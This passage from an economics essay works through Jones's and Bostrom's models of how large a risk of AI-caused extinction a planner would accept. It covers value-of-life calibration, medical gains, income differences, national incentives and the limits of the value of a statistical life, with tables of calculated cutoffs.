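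At 10% growth, people with AI still fall slightly short of the ceiling. With γ = 2 and v = 6, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458 with AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29.0%. The entries below for other values of v and the later variations on Jones's assumptions are new calculations from his equations.

| v | Unlimited, γ = 2 | Unlimited, γ = 3 | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 3 |
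|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 74% | 34.7% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 28.6% | 69% | 32.2% | 27.9% |
| 4.5 | 31.8% | 27.5% | 63% | 30.2% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 30.4% | 26.9% | 59% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| 9 | 28.8% | 26.3% | 52% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| 12 | 27.9% | 26.0% | 48% | 27.2% | 25.8% |

When γ is 2 or 3, choosing v = 6 instead of v = 4.5 now changes the cutoff by less than two percentage points. The choice has a larger effect under logarithmic utility, because the gains from consumption are so large that the planner still has to weigh them against the value of being alive.

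These cutoffs reverse some of the earlier conclusions. If AI's only benefit is 10% growth, a planner with γ = 2 would reject a risk of 16.2%, the AI researchers' mean estimate, at every v in the range. If AI also halves mortality, that planner would accept this risk at every v. Irving's estimate of 50% remains unacceptable when γ is 2 or 3.

Most of the change comes from medicine. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 and v = 6 would be 25.8%. Raising growth to 10% as well would add only about three percentage points.

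### Why the value of a year cancels out

Jones explains the result by saying that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so if each year is worth more, the loss and the gain grow in the same proportion. Extra consumption, by contrast, can add at most 1/(γ−1), however much people value being alive.

Suppose that wellbeing stays at 6 forever and AI's only effect is to halve mortality. The planner's weights make the future worth 1/0.02 = 50 years without AI and 1/0.015 = 66.7 years with it. Total welfare is then 300 without AI and 400 with it. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 25%, which brings the 400 back down to 300. If wellbeing were 12, the totals would be 600 and 800, and the highest acceptable risk would still be 25%.

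The same reasoning applies to the model in which a planner decides how long to run a risky AI. Jones notes that only the sum of the extinction hazard and ordinary mortality matters there. If AI lowers mortality by Δm a year while it runs, the condition for starting changes from h < g/v to

h < g/v + Δm

With v = 6 and growth of 10%, cutting annual mortality by half a percentage point raises the highest acceptable hazard from 1.67% to 2.17% a year. An AI with a 2% hazard, which should never be run without that cut, then becomes worth running. If the hazard is below 0.5% a year, starting is worthwhile at any v, because AI then prevents more deaths than it is expected to cause.

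### How large and how early the medical gains must be

Longer lives contribute 1 − r1/r0 to the cutoff, which equals (m0 − m1)/r0, where m0 and m1 are the mortality rates without and with AI. Each reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the mortality rate therefore raises this contribution by five percentage points. With γ = 2 and v = 6, cutting mortality by 13%, from 1% to 0.87%, would contribute as much to the cutoff as unlimited consumption does.

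When the medical gains are smaller, v matters again. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, to 0.9%, the γ = 2 cutoff for unlimited consumption would be 5% + 0.95 × δ0, which is 20.8% at v = 2, 11.8% at v = 6 and 8.7% at v = 12.

Jones also assumes that mortality falls immediately. New treatments usually need years of trials, and then more time to reach most of the world. If consumption became unlimited at once but mortality halved only after 20 years, the cutoff for γ = 2 and v = 6 would be 24.1% instead of 30.4%.

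Medicine would improve even without AI. Jones's baseline includes ordinary consumption growth but holds mortality at 1%. If other research would lower mortality to 0.75% anyway, only the remaining quarter of a point is due to AI, and the cutoff falls to 20.0%. A planner who uses Jones's 30% is therefore assuming a large, early improvement in health that only AI could deliver.

### Patience and population growth

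Without medical gains, lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% reduces the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2% for γ = 2 and from 26.9% to 91.0% for γ = 3.

The effective discount rate is now 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The future therefore counts as 1/0.0055 = 182 years without AI and 1/0.0005 = 2,000 years with it, so longer lives alone justify an extinction risk of up to 1 − 182/2,000, or 91%. Raising v from 2 to 12 changes the cutoff when γ = 2 by only half a percentage point.

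The 91% cutoff for γ = 2 depends heavily on how close the discount rate is to zero. It would be 73.6% if AI reduced mortality to 0.6% instead of 0.5%. If AI reduced mortality to 0.45%, the discount rate would be zero, the future with AI would have infinite value, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. These two mortality rates differ by 0.15 percentage points, which is far too small a difference for anyone to forecast.

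Part of this comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. His planner counts the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, including the extra descendants.

To check whether permanent population growth is essential, Jones gives an example with a fixed number of births. Each year N people are born, and each lives for LE years with constant wellbeing u(c). Once the population has settled, welfare without discounting is

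W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. The value of a year of life cancels out of the calculation. Jones concludes that the constant birth rate is not important.

The population in the example doubles, because people who live twice as long overlap with twice as many others, but it need not grow forever. If people instead had fewer children as they lived longer, and the birth rate fell by the same half a percentage point as mortality, r would stay at 2%. The cutoff for γ = 2 and v = 6 would then go back to 7.1%, even though people lived to 200 on average. A planner who only adds up years of wellbeing is indifferent between one person living for 200 years and two people living for 100 years each, one after the other.

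Longer lives therefore raise this planner's cutoff only if they increase the number of people alive at the same time. Many people would reject this, since they want medicine to help existing patients. A planner who counts only people now alive can leave births out of the discount rate and use ρ + m. Jones does not specify the birth rate separately, but if it is 1%, then ρ is 2%. The discount rate then falls from 3% to 2.5% when mortality halves. For γ = 2 and v = 6, this gives a cutoff of 23.8%, compared with 30.4% when the planner also counts future people.

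### Bostrom's rule for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) also counts only existing people but reaches much higher figures. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so in his view there is no safe option to compare the risk with.

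His simplest model leaves out consumption and discounting. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly mortality rates before and after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after it. Life expectancy is 1/m, so a launch with a risk x of killing everyone raises expected quality-adjusted life if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0. Rearranging gives

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

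Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also considers a much smaller gain, from 40 years to 60.

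| Quality of life after launch, relative to before | Highest risk for 1,400-year lives | Highest risk for 60-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 93.3% |

When quality of life doesn't change, Bostrom's expression is the same as Jones's 1 − r1/r0 without time preference or births. Bostrom's 97.1% is so high because he multiplies remaining life by 35, whereas Jones only doubles life expectancy.

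Discounting brings the two much closer together. Bostrom's later models include a 3% discount rate, which adds three percentage points to both mortality rates. With equal quality of life, the limit for 1,400-year lives is then 1 − 3.07/5.5, or 44%. That fits Bostrom's results for a world where waiting doesn't make AI safer. He finds that it is best there to launch at once if the risk is 20%, and never to launch if it is 50%.

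Discounting also exposes a conflict between age groups. At a 3% discount rate, somebody with 10 years left to live could accept an extinction risk of up to 76%, while somebody with 60 years left could accept only 34%. Bostrom agrees that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch of AI.

The simplest model also assumes that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, because few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If the value of remaining life rose only with the square root of its length, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 83% for 1,400-year lives and from 33% to 18% for 60-year lives. Jones's cancellation relies on the same assumption, that a person's 150th year is worth as much as their 50th.

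Bostrom's later models include a milder form of this caution and assume that safety research reduces the risk over time. In one example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. With a 3% discount rate, and if life becomes twice as good after launch, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 20.6%. Across many such cases, he favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

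### Converting the quality ratio into a value of life

Bostrom's ratio q1/q0 has a counterpart in Jones's model, which is wellbeing with unlimited consumption divided by wellbeing today, or ū/v. Because ū is v + 1/(γ−1),

q1/q0 = 1 + 1/((γ−1)v)

| v | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

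With γ = 2 and v = 6, even infinite wealth makes a year of life only 1.17 times as good as it is today. For infinite wealth to make it twice as good, (γ−1)v would have to equal 1. That would require a year of life to be worth just one year of consumption if γ = 2, which is Rosen's lower bound, or γ to be about 1.17 if v = 6, which is close to logarithmic utility. To make a year of life ten times as good, (γ−1)v would have to equal one ninth, so with γ = 2 a year of life would be worth about six weeks of consumption.

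With 60-year lives, using Jones's ratio of 1.17 in Bostrom's rule gives a limit on acceptable extinction risk of 42.9%, compared with 66.7% for a ratio of 2. The limit falls from 55.6% at v = 2 to 38.5% at v = 12. With 1,400-year lives, the same change in v lowers the limit only from 98.1% to 97.4%.

Ordinary growth lowers the quality ratio further. In Jones's baseline with γ = 2, average wellbeing is 6.5 without AI and 7 with unlimited consumption, so unlimited consumption makes life only 1.08 times as good. Combined with the 25% reduction in the discount rate, this gives a cutoff of 1 − 0.75 × 6.5/7, which is 30.4% again. Jones's singularity cutoff is therefore Bostrom's rule with discounting and a quality ratio of 1.08.

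### Benefits that consumption cannot buy

The best argument for a higher ratio is that Jones's ceiling applies only to consumption. His utility function describes how much people gain from having more to spend while their bodies, abilities and choices stay the same. In 1900 nobody could buy antibiotics at any income, and someone who looked only at how people then valued extra spending could not have worked out what antibiotics would be worth.

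Bostrom expects superintelligence to change much more than income. He imagines treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, restore worn joints and return old people to youthful health. People might also recover lost abilities or gain stronger ones, and share their longer lives with friends and family. The value of these benefits need not be limited to ū.

Still, a ratio of 2 is a strong claim. It means that the improvement is worth as much as being alive today, or $240,000 a year with Jones's original figures. Someone who believed it would accept up to a 50% chance of dying in exchange for the chance to live that better life for the same number of years. At a ratio of 10, they would accept up to a 90% chance.

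Some evidence Bostrom cites suggests that better health alone would not be enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a study in which Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month. If 11 months in excellent health are worth no more than 12 months in their current health, the quality ratio for those patients is at most 12/11, or about 1.09.

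Bostrom uses the study differently, to argue against what he calls the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life. He thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might remove. The patients' answers support him on the value of staying alive. But they also imply that even very sick people value a year of their present life nearly as much as a healthy one, which makes a ratio of 2 harder to defend. The remaining case for such a ratio depends on abilities and experiences that nobody has had, so no survey or wage study can measure their value.

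If life after AI were twice as good as life today, a higher v would raise the cutoff instead of lowering it. With γ = 2 for ordinary growth, Jones's discount rates and halved mortality, the cutoff would rise from 53% at v = 2 to 61% at v = 12. This is because doubling the quality of life is worth more to people who already value life highly, while the benefit of extra consumption does not depend on v.

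### Objections to gambling for longer lives

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. One commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He also thinks governments already give little weight to people who might live in distant millennia.

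Giving future people even some weight changes Bostrom's results considerably. Another commenter rebuilt his basic timing model with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In this version, existing people do best by waiting about eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, leaving 1,008, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

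Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit objects in the same discussion that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly balances out, because people who want more time for their children also want cures for their parents. He accepts that a wish for humanity to survive could matter, but leaves it to an analysis he has not yet written. That is a large omission, since this wish is the main reason many people consider extinction worse than a large number of individual deaths.

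Haggstrom also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers a related complaint about the surgery comparison by saying that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. His reply defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result for everyone else.

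Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die. Another objection is that the rule would then permit killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Bostrom responds that the simple model is only a test of whether average life expectancy rises, and that a risk below the limit is not necessarily acceptable. He adds that the model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a dangerous technology to develop.

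Other commenters object that people might live longer without superintelligence, either through biotechnology or by having their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify waiting longer, and he models a sharp fall in mortality before launch. But he thinks progress against ageing has been slow so far, and he notes that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen. He accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could delay the best launch date considerably, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

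Some also point out that AI could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Jones and Bostrom both give the bad outcome a value of zero, so any chance of a worse outcome would lower their limits on acceptable risk.

Finally, the calculations assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires could live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If one person in ten could live that long, the average would reach 176 years, and Bostrom's rule would allow a risk of 77%, even though nine in ten of the people facing that risk would gain no extra years.

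## Applying the threshold to richer and poorer people

Jones's value of 6 describes an American with average consumption. If the same utility function applies to everyone and γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much would accept twice the risk of extinction for unlimited consumption, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept half the risk. A planner deciding for everyone has to combine these thresholds and ask whether the function describes people in much poorer countries at all.

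### One utility function, many cutoffs

With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. In the simplest gamble, between today's consumption and unlimited consumption, the cutoff is 1 − (7 − 1/c)/7, which simplifies to

δ* = 1/(7c)

The same steps with γ = 3 and a ceiling of 6.5 give a cutoff of 1/(13c²). These cutoffs are new calculations from Jones's formulas, as are the other figures below that no source reports.

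| Consumption | Wellbeing, γ = 2 | v, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 5.0 | 2.5 | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Average | 6.0 | 6 | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Double the average | 6.5 | 13 | 7.1% | 1.9% |

The poorer person has less to lose and more to gain, because their wellbeing is 5 instead of 6, which puts it 2 below the ceiling instead of 1. Ordinary growth of 2% a year halves all three cutoffs for γ = 2. With logarithmic utility, income barely affects the cutoff, which for growth of 10% a year is 39% at half the average consumption and 34% at double.

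Jones expects people in the poorest countries, and Americans on low incomes, to be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption does them more good. He expects rich people to be much less willing. He makes these remarks about his simpler model, in which a planner chooses how long to run a risky AI. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% annual hazard, everyone in that model wants to stop when their consumption reaches 1.57 times today's American average. Someone who starts at half the average would run the AI for 11.5 years, at a total risk of 10.8%, while an average American would run it for 4.5 years. Someone who starts at double the average is already past the stopping level and would not run it at all.

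The function counts extremely poor lives as worse than death. Wellbeing reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's original figure of $40,000. At one fiftieth of the average, roughly the living standard of the least developed countries, wellbeing is 7 − 50, or −43. Poor people do not behave as if they would rather be dead, so the function can't be right at such low consumption, and Jones's remark about the poorest countries needs other support.

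### Two ways of valuing life in poorer countries

The usual alternative is to scale the VSL in proportion to income, which the OECD recommends as the default for comparing countries. A country with half of America's income gets half of America's VSL, so a year of life is still worth the same number of years of consumption. If v is 6 in every country, the cutoff for γ = 2 is 14.3% in all of them.

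This is hard to reconcile with a single utility function. For v to stay at 6 with γ = 2, the ceiling on utility must rise from 7 for Americans to 14 for people in a country with half of American consumption, and to 350 for people in a country with one fiftieth. Unlimited wealth would then, implausibly, make the poorest people 50 times as well off as Americans with the same unlimited wealth.

Courard-Hauri and Lauer suggest a more sensible reading in *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously*. They argue that differences in the VSL reflect how much people value extra money, rather than how much they value their own lives. If a year of life is worth the same to everyone and the VSL is proportional to income, an extra dollar does twice as much good for someone with half the income. (With γ = 2 and the same utility function for everyone, it does four times as much.) Each country then measures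 wellbeing on its own scale, which isn't a problem for its own cutoff because the cutoff compares the country's future with its present.

The data can help to choose between the two approaches. For an average American with γ = 2, Jones's function puts the income elasticity of the VSL at γ + 1/v, so the VSL rises by about 2.2% for each 1% rise in income, as calculated earlier. If that American's VSL is $10 million, the function implies a VSL of about $2.1 million for someone with half the consumption and about $43 million for someone with double.

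Researchers find much smaller differences. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) combined wage studies, and *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi) did the same with surveys. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* used both kinds of study from 49 countries. Its main estimates of the income elasticity were around 1.0 to 1.1, with wider ranges when it split the countries by income.

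| Source | Richer populations | Poorer populations |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman | 0.5 to 0.7 (United States) | just above 1.0 (all other countries) |
| Masterman and Viscusi | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| OECD | −0.6 to 1.5 | 1.16 to 2.14 |
| Jones's function, γ = 2 | 2.2 at average US consumption | 2.4 at half of it |

This puzzle is older than the debate about AI. Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that high risk aversion implies an equally high income elasticity, but the estimates available to him were only 0.5 to 0.6. Even a γ below 1 was hard to reconcile with those estimates. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2009), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, found a stronger response to income among American workers and considered the discrepancy resolved. But the later American estimates in the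 table are low, as are those of Newbold and colleagues.

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023) applies the puzzle to Jones's model. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8, too low for wellbeing to have a ceiling. This conclusion assumes that rich and poor people have the same utility function. Someone who doubts that assumption can keep γ at 2 for the gains each person would get from AI and use the elasticity only to set v for each income group.

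Under the second reading, v rises with income only if the elasticity is above 1. The table uses v = 6 at average American consumption and shows the cutoff for unlimited consumption, assuming no ordinary growth.

| Consumption | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | One function, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fiftieth of the US average | 2.3% | 14.3% | 54% | worse than death |
| Half | 10.5% | 14.3% | 19.1% | 28.6% |
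| Double | 19.1% | 14.3% | 10.5% | 7.1% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, poor people are the most cautious, which is the reverse of Jones's prediction. Few would defend this result for the poorest countries, where v would be about 42. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, say that elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 look nonsensical when applied to much poorer populations.

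The OECD recommends testing an elasticity of 1.5 for poorer countries. For Tanzania, this lowers the VSL from about $240,000 to $127,000. If v is 6 at the higher VSL, it is 3.2 at the lower one, and the cutoff rises from 14.3% to 24%. So on this evidence, poorer countries could accept more risk than America, though the difference would be smaller than Jones's function implies. There is little evidence that poorer people within rich countries would accept more risk than richer people there.

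### Combining people into one cutoff

Suppose the same wellbeing function applies to everyone, and half the population consumes 0.5 times the average while the other half consumes 1.5 times, so average consumption is still 1. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 5 for the poorer half and 6.33 for the richer half, which averages 5.67. If everyone who survives reaches the ceiling of 7, the cutoff is 1 − 5.67/7, or 19%. A planner who looked only at average consumption would set the cutoff at 14.3%.

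Because everybody reaches the same ceiling, the combined cutoff is the average of the two personal cutoffs, 28.6% for the poorer half and 9.5% for the richer half. The two halves disagree sharply about risks between those cutoffs. At a 15% risk, for example, the gamble raises expected wellbeing from 5 to 5.95 for the poorer half and lowers it from 6.33 to 5.95 for the richer half. The planner goes ahead because the poorer half gains more than the richer half loses.

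Inequality also affects the calibration. Under Jones's function, the VSL rises so steeply with income that the average VSL in this population would be 29% higher than the VSL of a person with average consumption. If $10 million is the population average, the fitted ceiling is 5.6 instead of 7, and the combined cutoff rises again, to 23.8%.

None of this happens if v is 6 for everyone, because the cutoff is then 14.3% however the planner weights rich and poor.

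The single function soon gives implausible results when applied to the whole world. If an eighth of humanity consumed one fiftieth of the American average and everyone else consumed the average, total wellbeing today would be slightly negative, so the planner would accept any risk of extinction for unlimited consumption.

The 19% also assumes that everyone shares in the wealth. If unlimited consumption goes only to some people, the rest face the risk and get nothing for it:

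| Who reaches the ceiling | Average wellbeing if humanity survives | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.00 | 19.0% |
| Only the poorer half | 6.67 | 15.0% |
| Only the richer half | 6.00 | 5.6% |

The case for the gamble therefore rests mostly on making poor people rich. If the richer half became infinitely wealthy while the poorer half lost a quarter of its consumption, average wellbeing would not change, and no risk of extinction would be worth taking. An AI that drives down wages could cause such a loss even without an accident or misuse.

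### A cutoff that falls as societies grow richer

Ordinary growth turns today's average American into the richer person in these examples. After 20 years of growth at 2%, consumption is 1.49 times as high and v has risen from 6 to 9.4. With γ = 2, the cutoff for the simplest gamble falls from 14.3% to about 9.6%. If the planner also expects further ordinary growth, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 4.8%. In that second case, a technology with a 6% risk would be worth adopting now but not in 20 years, unless safety research had reduced the risk by then.

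Whether the cutoff falls also depends on the elasticity over time within one country. If the VSL only keeps pace with income (an elasticity of 1), as the OECD recommends assuming for future policy, v stays at 6 and the cutoff stays at 14.3%. The data can't settle this, because when the OECD used changes within countries, the confidence interval for the elasticity ran from −1.5 to 4.8, which includes both 1 and 2.2.

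Trammell and Aschenbrenner study what the same force does to spending on safety. In their main model, better technology raises both potential output and the annual extinction hazard, h. A planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Once the planner starts to make sacrifices, the best policy satisfies

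C^(1−γ) = β × h × V

Here C is consumption, V is the value of humanity's future, and β is the percentage rise in the hazard when people consume 1% more of what they could. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the harm from the added danger.

When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while V approaches a limit, so the hazard has to fall. With γ = 2, doubling consumption roughly halves the hazard that the planner tolerates. While people are still poor, the planner makes no sacrifices and the hazard rises with technology. The two economists call this rise and later fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that researchers have described for pollution.

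In their example, γ is 1.5, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, and it starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden 10-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points because it shortens the dangerous period. If γ is 1 or below, the hazard never falls fast enough, and extinction is eventually certain. They set v at 4 for the present, below a recent American estimate of about 5, partly because their planner also acts for poorer countries. They would not have needed that adjustment if they had scaled the VSL in proportion to income.

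Jones's falling cutoff, which seems to favour delay, is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, which favours growth. A richer society should refuse gambles that a poorer one would take, and growth from safer sources makes a society cautious sooner. If growth can come only from the gamble itself, the society has to take the risk while it is still poor enough to find it acceptable.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contrasts Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model with a 2016 paper by Jones. In both, wealthier societies shift inventors from ordinary technology to safety. In Jones's more sophisticated model, growth does harm only by drawing inventors away from safety, whereas in Aschenbrenner's a larger economy is more dangerous each year, other things being equal.

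Both results describe what a planner should do, but real societies may fail to do it. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift to safety. It adds that an AI's values might become fixed before people recognize the danger, in which case greater wealth would come too late to help.

### Whose lives a government counts

Jones's planner acts for everyone, but national governments set budgets. Chevalier (2025) raises this problem in *Existential AI risk* when discussing how much Jones recommends spending on AI safety. When a country pays for vaccines or safer roads, its own citizens get most of the benefit, but if it prevents extinction, all other countries benefit too, whether or not they paid.

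The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8 billion people. With the OECD's VSLs of $8.5 million for Americans and $2.7 million for the world as a whole, American lives make up about 13% of the total value at stake. With the same VSL for everyone, they make up about 4%. A US government that counted only its own citizens would therefore ignore between 87% and 96% of the benefit of making AI safer.

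Chevalier looks for evidence in spending on asteroid defence. In 2022 NASA successfully changed the path of a harmless asteroid in a test called DART. She estimates that American efforts have halved a risk of 2.4 in a million a year of an impact fatal to the United States or a large part of it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Over ten years, the risk falls by 1.2 in 100,000.
2. For 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
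3. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, this comes to about $0.75 million for each death prevented.

The comparable figure in Jones's calibration is $7.5 million. Chevalier acknowledges that her estimate is rough. It would be higher if extra spending were less effective than the first dollars, or if she included the ongoing cost of monitoring.

If a tenth of the usual figure reflected how much Americans value their lives, v would fall from 6 to 0.6, which Rosen's argument rules out. Politics is a more likely explanation for the low figure. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, and only 9% said NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that governments may leave others to pay. Hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends much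 on asteroid defence.

Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with studies that put both its income per person and its VSL at about half the American level. The OECD, however, recommends a VSL of $8.4 million for the European Union, almost the same as for the United States. If Europeans had half the consumption of Americans and the same VSL, their v would be 12 instead of 6. With γ = 2, their cutoff for the simplest gamble would be 7.7%, so they would have reason to be more cautious than Americans.

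AI is a harder case than asteroids because taking the risk can be profitable. Chevalier worries that if the United States restrains its own AI companies, countries that need the immediate economic benefits more will take greater risks. Suppose each half of the population in the two-income example is a separate country, and the poorer one can build an AI that enriches only its own people. If everyone is counted, the gamble is worth taking only up to a 15% risk of extinction. The poorer country, counting only its own citizens, would accept up to 28.6%, and its decision would expose the richer country to the same risk.

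## Testing whether a value taken from small risks fits extinction

Economists estimate the VSL from annual death risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the extinction cutoff of 4.9% for γ = 2, v = 6 and 10% growth is about 500 times as large. To apply the VSL to extinction, Jones assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability, that a single formula describes the value of consumption from today's level to infinity, and that the death of everyone is as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Any of these assumptions could be wrong even if the VSL is accurate.

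### How far the VSL stretches

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) calls the VSL a "local measure", meaning the rate at which people trade money for safety when both amounts are small. In Jones's utility function, that rate quickly stops applying as the amounts grow.

An average American with γ = 2 and v = 6 has a wellbeing of 7 − 1/c. Suppose this person faces a single, immediate 10% risk of death, and any change in their consumption lasts for the rest of their life. Scaling the VSL in proportion to the risk would value it at 10% × 6, or 60% of consumption. But the most they would pay to avoid the risk is 37.5% of consumption, which makes 7 − 1/c equal to 0.9 × 6. The least they would accept for facing it is a tripling of consumption, which makes 0.9 × (7 − 1/c) equal to 6. These figures, and the others below that no source reports, are new calculations from Jones's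 formulas.

| Risk of death | VSL in proportion | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 1 in 7 | 86% | 46% | no amount is enough |
| Certain death | 600% | 86% | no amount is enough |

At a 1% risk the VSL is still a good guide. At 10% it understates the compensation more than threefold.

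The British economist Michael Jones-Lee worked out in 1974 when compensation runs out. Let L be the most wellbeing that any amount of money could give a living person, D the most they could get from leaving money to others when they die, and U their wellbeing now. Some payment can compensate for a risk p only if (1 − p) × L + p × D is greater than U. The highest risk that money can compensate is therefore

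p* = (L − U) / (L − D)

If D is as large as U, money can compensate even for certain death, because the person cares enough about what heirs would receive. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021), in *Online Appendix to “Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic”*, describe this as the case where the limit on utility at death is high relative to the person's present expected utility. With L = 7, U = 6 and D = 3, money can compensate for a risk of death of up to 25%. Extinction leaves no heirs, so D is zero and the maximum risk falls to 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%, which is Jones's cutoff for the simplest gamble. A parent's willingness to do dangerous work for the family's sake is therefore poor evidence of the extinction risk that parent would accept.

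The consumption needed to make a risk acceptable rises steeply near the cutoff. A 10% risk requires three times today's consumption, a 13% risk nearly ten times and a 14% risk 43 times, while no amount is enough for a 15% risk. Anyone who believes that wellbeing has a ceiling has to accept some limit of this kind, so the jump between 14% and 15% is no reason to change the cutoff, even if it seems odd.

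*How to value a person's life* draws a different lesson from the same curve. Cost-benefit analysis traditionally adds up the compensation that each person would need, which rises faster than the risk they face. Suppose one project exposes 100 people to a 1% risk of death each, and another exposes ten people to a 10% risk each. Both would kill one person on average. But the first group would together need about 6.5 times one person's annual consumption every year, and the second group would need 20 times, so the second project looks about three times as bad. Jones avoids this inconsistency because his planner adds up wellbeing instead of compensation.

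He also never multiplies the VSL by a large risk. He uses it only to estimate the difference in value between living as people do now and being dead, and small risks are enough for that if people weigh risks in proportion to their probability. Using a VSL that applies only to small changes in risk therefore doesn't alter his cutoff.

It is less certain that people do weigh probabilities in proportion. In the early 1980s Jones-Lee and colleagues asked a national sample of British people what they would pay for safety features in a car. One feature would reduce the driver's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 8, and another would reduce it to 5. The second reduction is two and a half times as large, but the average offers work out at about £44 and £60. The smaller reduction gave a VSL of £2.21 million and the larger one £1.21 million. In a separate question, 47% chose to reduce one risk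 by 1 in 100,000 when they could have reduced another by 5 in 100,000 instead.

If the value people put on safety drops by almost half between two such tiny reductions, we can't be confident about extending it to 5%. The best reply is that wage studies don't rely on hypothetical questions, though workers may misjudge small risks too. The direction of the error is unclear. If people pay too much attention to tiny risks, v is too high and the true cutoff is higher, but if they ignore risks too small to imagine, the true cutoff is lower.

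### Paying to escape certain death

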